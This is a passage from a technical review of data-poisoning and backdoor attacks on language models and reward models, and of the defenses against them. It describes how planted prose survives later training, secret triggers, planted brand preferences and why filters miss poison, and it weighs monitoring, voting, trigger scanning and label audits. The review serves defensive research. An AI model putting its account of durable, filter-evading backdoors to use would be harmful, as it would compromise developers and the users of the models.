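That is consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues, who planted a simpler behavior, used documents about eight times as long, and measured the result before tuning. Their 250 documents contain nearly as many tokens as the 2,500 that Hu and colleagues used. Planting any backdoor at all seems to take far fewer documents than planting a useful one that survives a full training pipeline.

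### Showing a behavior or stating a rule

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were sample dialogues, the format Zhang and colleagues used, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others, such as technical notes and forum answers, stated in plain prose that the trigger calls for the command.

The plain prose worked much better than the dialogues. With the file-path trigger, the final 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when trained on the prose, and on 3.2% when trained on the dialogues. The rates per individual try were 50.9% and 0.1%. With the rare string as the trigger, the dialogues had essentially no effect.

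Hu and colleagues suggest that poisoned dialogues teach a habit of responding in a certain way, which clean dialogues can later overwrite, while poisoned prose teaches something more like a fact. Later training shows the model how to use a command line but doesn't contradict the planted fact, so the model can use that fact in a format that didn't appear in the poisoned text.

The idea comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, described in a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog. Developers write documents that treat some claim as true and train a model on them. The model may then act on the claim, even though none of the documents demonstrate how. Hu and colleagues got a similar effect with a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

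Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20, so the greater variety may explain some of the difference. In the largest models that Graf and colleagues tested, unlabeled prose lasted no better than text with speaker labels. But that prose was still a question and its answer, and it gave an opinion about a brand instead of a rule for the model to follow.

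This distinction could matter for reward models. A document can state what makes an answer good without giving an example of a judgment. It is an open question whether a reward model would apply such a claim when it scores answers.

### A trigger that never appears in the training text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to give a secret response to a secret prompt even when neither is in its training data. Searching the data for either phrase would therefore not reveal the poisoning. The researchers developed the method so that dataset owners could find out whether someone had trained on their data.

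Much as Jian and Yang did with altered images, Bouaziz and colleagues searched for poisoned text that would change a model's parameters in nearly the same way as training on the secret itself. Words can't be varied smoothly like pixels, so the team adjusted the probability of each possible token at each position and then sampled tokens from those probabilities.

Less than 0.005% of the tokens had to be poison. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the secret responses appeared among the 20 most probable next tokens so often that the odds of a clean model matching them by chance were about 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is strong evidence that the model learned something from the poison, but the test is much easier to pass than one that requires the model to write the response.

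The method has other limits as a threat. Bouaziz and colleagues needed to know how the target model splits text into tokens. They also assumed knowledge of its design, although the poison worked across model sizes. The poison was a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality filter flagged all of it. The researchers didn't test whether the secret survives later training.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

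In the table above, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for brand preferences, though their experiment differed in almost every respect. Their two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect after tuning.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Planted behavior | One fixed command after a trigger | A preference for one brand, with no trigger |
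| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | About 100 million at every size | 2.6 million in the smallest model, 52 million in the largest |
| Variety of the poison | Up to 500,000 documents | 40 question-and-answer pairs per brand |
| Later training | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |
| Measure | Whether the model writes the command | Which of two given answers is more probable |

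In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest but kept less of the effect, so the total dose doesn't explain why the effect shrank. The amount of later training doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the backdoor lasted through more stages of later training than the brand preference did.

The planted behavior is a better explanation. Ordinary web pages contain a lot about Boeing and Airbus, and chat data teaches models how to answer comparison requests. Larger models may learn more from both and so correct a planted opinion more fully. Clean data contains nothing about what to do when a file path includes a certain word, so the larger model's better memory helps the attacker.

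The variety of the poisoned text probably matters too. To reach 52 million tokens, Graf and colleagues' largest model must have been trained on each of its 40 pairs more than 20,000 times. It may have memorized the wording without forming a preference that carries over to chat. The way the effect was measured could also matter, because a model can assign one answer a slightly higher probability without ever writing it.

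The upward trend is less secure than Hu and colleagues suggest. They report that success rose with model size in every configuration, but it didn't rise consistently at their smaller doses. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate after all training was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These were single runs, and the larger models had larger corpora, so the figures don't establish a different trend. But they make it risky to extend the trend from a 0.1% dose to frontier models, where an attacker would control a far smaller share of the data.

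Comparisons across model sizes also depend on how long each model trained. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with size. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same corpus, so their smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest on 25. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter at every size. Zhang and colleagues, who also used the same corpus for every model, found that larger models were more prone to repeating their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

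The brand experiments are the closer match for a reward model, because the attacker wants one answer to score above another. They give little reason to think that a planted preference would become more durable with scale, though a trigger might.

### What this means for a reward model

Most of these backdoors make a model write something, which a reward model that outputs a score can't do. The model's internal reaction to the trigger could still survive, and it might raise or lower the score.

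An attacker would have trouble predicting whether the trigger would raise or lower a reward model's score. Clean preference pairs don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the reward model how to score it. A backdoor that makes a language model write gibberish after the trigger might even lower the score of any answer containing it, if the reward model associates the trigger with bad text. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, so the same backdoor could make it write nonsense instead. That would disrupt the grading, but it wouldn't favor the attacker's answers.

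A planted preference can affect a reward model more directly, because a reward model ranks answers. Ranking may also be easier to corrupt than writing. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes language models trained by DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favored a negative stance toward AI. The trained models assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but wrote such answers less reliably on new prompts. Tests of what a model writes could therefore understate the effect on a reward model. But the ranking test used pairs the models had trained on, so memorization may explain part of the gap.

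On the available evidence, a planted brand preference would probably be weak by the time it reached the reward model's scores. In the largest models that Graf and colleagues tested, a preference of at most about three percentage points remained after fine-tuning alone. Preference training might reduce it further, unless the training data never compares the two brands.

If the language model shares the reward model's poisoned base, even a backdoor that rarely works could matter. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to each prompt (16 in the experiment by Hu and colleagues), so the rate of at least one success in 32 tries roughly indicates how often the reward model could reinforce the attacker's answer.

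### Testing a reward model on a poisoned base

The most expensive part of a direct test may already exist. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Starting from models like these, a research group could proceed as follows:

1. Take a clean model and one with planted brand preferences, both before and after instruction tuning.
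2. Train a reward model from each on the same clean preference pairs, saving copies along the way.
3. Give every copy new questions with two answers that are identical except for swapped brand names.
4. Compare how often, and by how much, each reward model scores the attacker's brand higher.

Zhang and colleagues chose the favored brand in each pair at random, so a general tendency to prefer famous brands shouldn't produce a false result. Saving copies of the model during later training would show whether the bias fades steadily or stops fading partway, as the gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models did.

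The researchers should repeat the test with preference data that includes honest comparisons of the same brands. If later training changes only what its data covers, the bias should shrink when these comparisons are included and persist when they are left out. To test a backdoor, they could add the trigger to one of two identical answers and check whether its score changes, and in which direction.

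The test needs many questions. Zhang and colleagues held out 500 questions about products, enough to detect a difference of roughly six percentage points between two reward models. Detecting the 2.6 points that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model would take about 3,000 questions. Measuring the gap between the two answers' scores would probably detect smaller biases than counting how often each answer scores higher.

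If any bias remains, the group could run three rounds in which the reward model labels unlabeled brand comparisons and then retrains on its own labels. A model with a small inherited preference would label the closest comparisons in the attacker's favor, and training on those labels might strengthen the preference. The confidence threshold could prevent this, because the model would be least sure about those comparisons.

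## Which defenses work, and against which attack?

No defense tested so far stops every attack through unlabeled data. On image classifiers, monitoring the training process detected every poisoned image in Carlini's chain, but no defense tried reliably removed a trigger backdoor. The main tests on reward models used flipped labels rather than poisoned unlabeled data, and in those tests no defense helped when the reward model was a language model.

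| Defense | Chain (targeted attack) | Trigger (backdoor) | Tested on reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring how predictions change | Found every poisoned picture | Untested | No |
| Clustering similar examples | Found the blended pictures | Untested | No |
| Repairing the finished model | Untested | Weak at best | No |
| Partition and vote | Guarantee covers fewer examples than the attack used | Guarantee covers fewer examples than the attack used | No, only on language models |
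| Removing outliers or adding noise | Poor fit | Untested | Yes, against flipped labels |
| Scanning for triggers | Not designed for it | Often worked, on poison from other sources | No |

### Controlling what enters the pool

Content hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier, stop an attacker from swapping pictures in a published dataset. Carlini and colleagues patched the most popular download tool so that it can check these hashes. But the check only detects changes, so it doesn't stop an attacker who wrote the original text, such as a web comment or a Stack Exchange post.

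"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two defenses for Wikipedia snapshots: saving articles in random order, so that an attacker can't time an edit to land just before an article is saved, or holding edits back long enough for trusted moderators to undo bad ones. Holding edits back makes the snapshot slightly out of date, and neither defense helps against an edit that moderators miss.

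Deduplication removes repeated examples, and repetition helps an attacker a little. Shejwalkar and colleagues raised their backdoor's success rate against UDA from 81.5% to 84.3% by filling the same poison budget with copies of fewer pictures. Deduplication would probably have removed most of the poison in the brand experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which had only 4,000 different dialogues. It would have done much less against Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned prose came in 50 styles. Removing near-duplicates might also break a chain of pictures, since neighboring pictures are almost identical, but this is untested.

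Quality filters and automatic rewriting are better at removing odd trigger strings than opinions written in normal sentences.

Developers can also limit how much data any one person contributes. Wu and colleagues point out that just 70 annotators labeled the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in one publicly available safety dataset, so four malicious annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. They recommend using many annotators, giving each a small share, and taking a majority vote on every pair.

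A cap on each user's share of the unlabeled data would have to be very low. InstructGPT's cap allowed one user up to 0.6% of the reinforcement learning prompts, while Shejwalkar and colleagues needed only 0.2% of the training examples for most of their backdoors. With a cap of 0.05%, an attacker would need four accounts to reach that share, which is a small obstacle unless accounts are hard to get.

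A stricter rule would let outsiders supply only prompts and have the developer's own model write both answers, so that an attacker couldn't choose which answer contains a trigger. The developer would lose human-written answers like those on Stack Exchange, and nobody seems to have measured how well the rule protects a reward model.

### Checking labels with a model that never learned them

A developer can check pseudo-labels before retraining on them, but how well this works depends heavily on the checker. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes 3% of the labels but none of the pictures. It plants a backdoor that works on 99.7% of pictures with the trigger.

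One check compares a picture's label with the labels of the pictures most similar to it. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. On an attack meant to get dogs classified as cats, the check scored 0.546 when it used the poisoned classifier to find similar pictures, and 0.967 when it used a public image encoder that had never seen the labels. The poisoned classifier had learned to fit the false labels, so they no longer looked out of place.

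A reward model that reviews its own pseudo-labels has the same problem. The second reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* avoids it because it learned only from human-verified pairs.

A defense can score well on detection and still leave part of an attack in place. On dogs and cats, a rival method left 2.6 times as much of the attack as Dey and Islam's preferred audit, although it had the better detection score on two of the four class pairs they tested. Their audit deleted 6% of the data and removed the backdoor completely for one pair, but about a quarter of the attack remained for the other three. An attacker who knew the audit could get around it. No label check will catch Shejwalkar and colleagues' trigger attack, because its labels are correct.

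### Monitoring how predictions change

Carlini designed a defense around the way a label spreads along the chain. An ordinary unlabeled picture resembles many others, so many of them influence its label. A picture in the chain takes its label mostly from the neighboring poisoned pictures. The defense looks for this pattern:

1. The developer trains the classifier on the whole pool and records its predictions for every unlabeled picture after each epoch, or pass over the data.
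2. For each picture, the developer calculates how much the prediction changed from one epoch to the next.
3. The developer compares each picture's changes with those of every other picture one epoch later.
4. Pictures whose changes closely track those of a few others are flagged as suspicious.
5. The developer removes the flagged pictures and trains again from the start.

The comparison in step 3 is a distance. If Δᵢ(t) is the change in the prediction for picture i after epoch t, then

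$$D(i, j) = \sum_{t} \lVert \Delta_i(t) - \Delta_j(t+1) \rVert^2$$

Carlini's version also compares the predictions at the end of the period. A small distance suggests that picture i influenced picture j. If the probability of "bird" rises by 0.3 for one blend in epoch 20 and by the same amount for the next blend in epoch 21, that step adds nothing to the distance. If an ordinary picture's probability rises by only 0.05 in epoch 21, the step adds 0.25², or about 0.06. The defense averages the distance over each picture's five closest neighbors, though using two to ten works about as well.

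In a test on FixMatch with 40 labels and 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average was about 0.02 for clean pictures and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one. Whenever the attack succeeded, the defense separated the two groups perfectly. When the attack failed, the defense still found all the poisoned pictures but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Removing those clean pictures did not significantly change accuracy. The clean pictures closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so the classifier loses little without them.

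The defense's main drawback is that it requires training twice. Carlini expects later attacks to defeat it, and didn't test it on backdoors. The defense would probably miss the trigger attack at first, because the classifier recognizes a poisoned horse image by its resemblance to many clean ones.

The defense is also untested on reward models and would need adapting. Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling labels its pool only three times, which gives only two changes in prediction per pair to compare. The developer would have to record predictions more often, and each recording means running the reward model over the whole pool. Comparing every pair with every other pair in a pool of 656,000 would also take about 170 times as many comparisons as for the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10.

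### Clustering and privacy

Carlini's clustering defense is based on the pictures themselves rather than on the training process. It repeatedly merges the most similar pictures into groups and then removes the largest group. This found the poisoned pictures because blends of the same two photographs have similar pixels. But an attacker could shift each picture slightly or change its colors, making the pixels differ without changing how the classifier responds. The defense depends on its measure of distance, and text has no obvious equivalent of comparing pixels. A measure based on shared words would miss paraphrases.

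An even simpler search looks for three pictures that lie on a straight line, as blends do. It took less than ten minutes on a graphics processor, but it can't detect the smoother chains that Carlini made with an image generator.

All of these methods leave a small set of suspicious examples that people could review. Carlini notes that this can be quicker than labeling, because the reviewer only has to decide whether a picture looks anything like a dog, not which of 100 breeds it shows.

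Carlini judged two general defenses a poor fit. Fine-tuning on clean data might remove the attack, but developers who use semi-supervised learning usually lack a large clean dataset. Differentially private training adds noise so that no single example has much effect, but its protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned examples grows, so it is only useful against a few.

### Repairing the model after training

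Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five defenses against their trigger attack, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate for four of them in percent, with accuracy on ordinary pictures in brackets.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, FixMatch | CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | SVHN, FixMatch | SVHN, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 (93.5) | 84.3 (90.6) | 97.1 (94.5) | 83.7 (93.2) |
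| Fine-tuning | 81.5 (92.9) | 76.8 (90.7) | 95.2 (93.4) | 79.4 (92.1) |
| Fine-pruning | 82.6 (91.7) | 81.8 (88.9) | 98.1 (95.1) | 80.8 (92.8) |
| Attention distillation | 64.0 (88.4) | 61.3 (87.1) | 92.1 (82.3) | 80.4 (84.3) |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 89.3 (93.2) | 86.1 (90.0) | 97.1 (94.0) | 84.1 (93.1) |

*Fine-tuning*, which continues training on the labeled pictures, reduced the attack's success rate by two to eight percentage points. Stronger fine-tuning weakened the backdoor further but made the classifier too inaccurate to use.

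*Fine-pruning* first removes the neurons that ordinary pictures don't activate, because the backdoor may depend on them. On SVHN with FixMatch, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the researchers removed 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer.

*Attention distillation* fine-tunes a copy of the classifier, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. It did best on CIFAR-10, though it lowered accuracy by several points. On SVHN it lowered accuracy far more and hardly weakened the backdoor, because fine-tuning had not produced a good copy for the original to match.

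*Anti-backdoor learning* flags examples whose penalty drops quickly during training, on the assumption that a model learns poisoned examples unusually fast, and then trains the model to unlearn the flagged examples. It couldn't separate poisoned pictures from clean ones in FixMatch, because FixMatch's heavy distortions kept the penalty about equally high for both. Reward models don't use such distortions, but the confidence threshold might cause a similar problem. If training continues from the model that assigned the labels, every pair that passes a threshold of 0.8 starts with a penalty below 0.23, whether or not an attacker wrote it.

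The fifth defense, STRIP, screens inputs without changing the classifier. It distorts each input heavily and flags it if the predicted class stays the same. STRIP caught more than 90% of the images with the trigger on SVHN with FixMatch, where the backdoor worked almost every time, but failed in the other three settings. It therefore seems to work only against backdoors that almost always succeed.

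### Defenses tested on reward models

Wu and colleagues tested defenses on reward models directly, though their attacker flipped labels. They tried three on the reward model built on LLaMA-7B, with 0.3% of the labels flipped:

- Outlier detection removes pairs whose text embeddings look unusual.
- Loss filtering trains a reward model, discards the pairs with the highest penalty, and trains again.
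- ALIBI adds noise for differential privacy and then corrects for it statistically.

None of the three defenses tested on larger reward models had a significant effect. A fourth, Meta-Sift, needed too much computation to test on them. ALIBI was more useful on smaller reward models. When 10% of the labels in a set of product recommendations were flipped, it reduced the success rate of attacks that promote a product from 100% to about 60%, and of attacks that demote one to about 40%.

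Loss filtering would probably do even worse against unlabeled poison than against flipped labels. A flipped label should at least have a high loss, because it contradicts what the reward model has learned from the unpoisoned labels. A pseudo-label starts with a low loss because it is the reward model's own confident prediction.

### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defense with a mathematical guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote. A fixed function of each example's content determines its part, so adding one example can't move any other. A planted example can therefore change at most one model's vote.

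Suppose 51 reward models compare two answers, and 35 prefer answer A while 16 prefer answer B. In the worst case, each planted pair turns one vote from A to B. Nine planted pairs would leave A ahead by 26 to 25, and a tenth would make B the winner. The result is therefore certain to survive any nine planted pairs, whatever they contain. In general, with n_A votes for the winner and n_B for the other answer, the guaranteed number is

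$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

if ties go against the winner. Altering an existing pair counts as two changes, because it removes one pair and adds another. The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger wouldn't fool the models without any poisoning.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model trains on so little of it. With CIFAR-10 split among 50 models, the predictions for at least half of the test pictures were guaranteed not to change if up to nine training pictures, or 0.018% of the training set, were added or removed. The models were 70% accurate together and 56% accurate individually, on average. Splitting the data among 250 models lowered the combined accuracy to 56% and the guarantee to five pictures. Carlini's chain used about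 50 pictures at its lowest poison rate and the trigger attack used 100, so neither falls within these guarantees.

Levine and Feizi got much better results from a semi-supervised version, in which every model learns from all the pictures but sees only its own share of the labels. Its guarantee covered 392 flipped labels at 89% accuracy. But the guarantee assumes that the attacker can change only the labels. It doesn't hold if the unlabeled pictures are poisoned, because every model would learn from even a single planted picture.

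Shared pseudo-labels break the guarantee for the same reason. If one reward model labels the whole pool before the developer splits it into parts, a planted pair that misleads that model can change labels in every part. To keep the guarantee, each model would have to label and train on its own part of the pool. The models could still share the annotations if the attacker can't alter them.

Even then, the guarantee would be small. Covering the 1,300 planted pairs estimated earlier would take at least 2,601 models that all agree. Each would get about 250 of the 656,000 unlabeled pairs, which is too few to be worthwhile.

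In practice, voting can protect against more poison than the guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split Anthropic's preference data into 20 parts and used DPO to train a language model on each. They poisoned 10% of the data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. The guarantees covered far less poison. Against nine changes to the data, the best method could guarantee that the first token of an answer would stay the same for only 42% to 62% of prompts. It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't force one particular harmful answer. If the attacker had to use the same nine changes against 100 prompts at once, that guarantee held for the first token on 93% to 99% of prompts, and for at least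 21 tokens on average.

All 20 models started from the same base model, so the guarantee covers only the preference data. Text planted in the base model's pretraining data could change all 20 votes. Extending the guarantee to pretraining data would require pretraining many base models on separate data, which would be extremely expensive.

Running many models is also slow. In another experiment by Ghitu and Wicker, 500 models on one graphics processor took 150 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Voting should suit reward models better than language models, because a reward model makes one choice between two answers instead of choosing hundreds of tokens in a row, but this is untested. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applied a different kind of guarantee to a very simple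 reward model, which computes a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model.

### Scanning a finished model for triggers

Several recent tools search a model for a trigger without access to its training data. One is Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It has the model generate text, looks for recurring fragments of memorized poison, and tests which ones change the model's behavior. It detected 36 of 41 language models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

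The method works only if the model reproduces some of its poisoned training data, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a second model made that text stand out.

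*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weights without running the model. The scanner's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It found none of 16 when the attacker had frozen some layers during training and filled them to mislead the scanner. That countermeasure requires control over training, so an attacker who can only plant unlabeled data couldn't use it.

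A poisoned model can also be trained to output its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for generating short triggers that made them misbehave on many prompts. Training the model to ignore the triggers found this way cut the attack success rate by 73% on average, and an input filter based on those triggers was 95.6% accurate. The method assumes that the developer knows what kind of misbehavior to look for, and the tests mainly covered poison in supervised fine-tuning data.

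A reward model that outputs only a score can't generate text, including a trigger, so most of these tools would need changes. But its developer knows what misbehavior to look for, because an attacker who wants to promote an answer needs the trigger to raise that answer's score. The developer could adapt the exhaustive token search by Christian and colleagues by adding each token in the vocabulary to the same set of ordinary answers and looking for tokens that raise every answer's score.

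This search could miss a trigger of several tokens, though results from image generators are encouraging. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary for triggers in small add-ons to image generators, where most fragments of longer triggers, and many similar tokens, also set off the backdoor. A trigger based on style or meaning would be much harder to find one token at a time.

*SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to a reward model to find the preference pairs that most influence its safety judgments. The method is designed for labeled preference data, not for pairs that the reward model labeled itself.

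### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained only on these examples, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean number lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

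Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4% German answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so either one could explain the German answers. The clean lists include the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clean data on other subjects doesn't provide this contrast. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, the German answers disappeared.

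The effect seen with hidden signals in numbers also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 digits with a white patch and a false label. After training on these, the classifier gave the false label to 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised this to 60.5%.

Something similar could happen with preference pairs that have the wrong winner. Suppose the planted pairs are all about vacuum cleaners, contain a trigger phrase, and favor the worse answer. A reward model trained on them alone might learn to prefer bad advice about vacuum cleaners. Honest pairs on the same subject would correct that, but could also teach the model to prefer bad advice only when the phrase is present. Honest pairs are less likely to help an attack whose planted pairs are correctly labeled, because they show that the better answer wins without the phrase too.

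Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and didn't test reward models or pretraining. Their result is still a reason not to judge a suspicious batch of data by training on it in isolation. They suggest removing features that identify the data's source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing sources, but they didn't test this defense.

### Options for developers of reward models

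The remaining proposals are untested against poisoned unlabeled data in a reward model, but the evidence suggests where each might help.

**More clean annotations** should help most against a preference inherited from the base model. Closing most of the gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models took roughly 100,000 annotated pairs, which would cost $10,000 to $70,000 at the prices Liu and colleagues give. Far fewer might be enough if the pairs were targeted, for example honest comparisons of competing brands. But annotations that never contain a backdoor's trigger don't train the reward model to ignore it, and extra labels did not reliably protect image classifiers from backdoors.

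**Comparing reward models built on different bases.** Two reward models trained on the same preference data should disagree about a trait that an attacker planted in only one of the base models. The comparison won't reveal poison in the shared preference data, and it could miss poisoned Common Crawl text that reached both base models.

**Human checks of pseudo-labels.** If planted pairs make up 0.4% of the training set, a random sample of 750 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one. But in a clean-label attack the reviewer would see a correct label and approve it. Reviewers are more likely to catch the false labels that appear once the backdoor has formed, especially if they check pairs whose winner changed between rounds.

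**Keeping unlabeled data away from safety judgments.** A developer could use only annotated pairs to teach a reward model which answers are dangerous. This would need a separate reward model for safety that never trains on unlabeled pairs, because even if the unlabeled pool contained no safety prompts, a trigger learned from shopping advice could also raise the score of a dangerous answer. The safety model could perform much worse without unlabeled pairs, which more than doubled PairRM's score on safety prompts.

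Some training **replaces the reward model with fixed rules** for scoring answers, for example by checking whether the solution to a math problem is correct. Sanderson and colleagues note that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to poison. This defense works only for questions with checkable answers, and it doesn't remove poison from the base model. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived this kind of training.

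## Why is poisoned unlabeled data hard to detect?

Developers use unlabeled data because nobody has to read it, so a defense that needs people to read all of it removes that advantage. Poison can be so rare that nearly all of an automatic detector's alarms are false, and a planted trigger can look the same as a feature that belongs in the data. Theorists have proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, but the attacker in those proofs trains the model, which someone who only plants data can't do.

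### The cost of checking everything

Carlini points out that a developer willing to pay people to inspect a whole unlabeled pool might as well pay them to label it. This is especially true of preference pairs, because a reviewer has to read the prompt and both answers to inspect a pair, and marking the better answer adds little work. At the prices Liu and colleagues report, annotating the 656,000 unlabeled pairs in the Llama3-8B experiment by He and colleagues would cost about $66,000 to $460,000.

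Carlini proposes having people check only the few examples that software flags. That works for blended photographs, because each one looks wrong on its own, but a planted preference pair may look fine. In a trigger attack, both answers can be readable and the better one can be marked as preferred. The sign of the attack is a phrase that recurs in the preferred answers, which a reviewer would notice only by comparing many pairs. Software can count how often each phrase appears in the preferred answer, and one that did so in 1,300 of 1,300 pairs would stand out. But ordinary phrases can also appear mostly in preferred answers, so someone still has to decide which ones an attacker planted.

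### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. The 95% is an assumption, and the 0.1% matches the false positive rate of Carlini's monitoring defense in the runs where the attack failed. The table applies this detector to two datasets. The first is a web corpus with 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The second is a pool of preference pairs with the 1,300 poisoned pairs estimated earlier.

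| | Web documents | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 million | 656,000 |
| Poisoned | 250 | 1,300 |
| Poisoned and flagged | about 238 | 1,235 |
| Clean but flagged | about 100,000 | about 655 |
| Poisoned share of flagged items | 0.2% | 65% |
| Poisoned but missed | about 12 | 65 |

The same detector is nearly useless for finding poison in the web corpus and quite good at finding it in the pool, because poison is about 800 times as common there. If q is the poison rate, d the share of poison the detector catches and f the share of clean data it wrongly flags, then

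$$\text{poisoned share of flagged items} = \frac{d\,q}{d\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

With these values of d and f, most alarms are false when the poison rate is below about 0.1% of examples. At a minute per item, one person could review the flagged pairs in about four working days, but the flagged web documents would take about ten months. For half the alarms in the web corpus to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 420,000.

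A developer could also skip the review and delete everything the detector flags. That would remove only 0.1% of the clean data and leave about 12 poisoned web documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison because so little is enough for an attack, but even an imperfect filter could force an attacker to plant much more. To get 250 documents past this detector, an attacker would have to plant 5,000, 20 times as many as without it.

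This estimate assumes the detector misses poison at random, but an attacker who knows what a filter looks for can write only poison that it misses. Hu and colleagues note that their prose documents contain little that a filter could flag. One document reads like a programmer's note about a routine fix and mentions the malicious command in passing. A filter could search for that command, but a document that plants a preference for one vacuum cleaner contains no comparable text to search for.

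A filter for planted brand opinions would tend to mistakenly flag honest product comparisons, and deleting those would remove the data most likely to correct a planted preference.

### Trigger or ordinary feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that no method can single it out without assuming something about the data or the attack.

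Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered dataset then leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Each poisoned picture showed a correctly labeled cat in a hat, which could easily occur in an unpoisoned dataset.

The attacker may not have to change the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can fool classifiers trained on the original ImageNet into answering "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

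Reward models have features like this too. For example, Kumar and colleagues found a preference for answers containing "I am a woman." Nobody planted that preference, but anyone who discovered it could use the sentence as a trigger. If an attacker had planted the same preference through similar data, a detector would have no basis for distinguishing it from the one that arose by accident.

Older statistical methods for contaminated data assume that the clean data follows a known pattern, such as a bell curve, and flag what doesn't fit. Nobody has such a description of photographs, and preference pairs are no easier to describe. Khaddaj and colleagues found that existing defenses rely on other assumptions, each of which can fail.

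| What the defense assumes | How the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal activity | An attacker who knows the defense can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | An attacker can use an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones | Poisoned examples with correct labels can improve it |
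| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Models also need features that appear in only a few examples |

The third assumption is a particular problem for self-labeled data because the trigger attack on image classifiers depends on correct pseudo-labels. The fourth assumption explains why defenses that split the data and take a vote can guarantee protection against only a small amount of poison.

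Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

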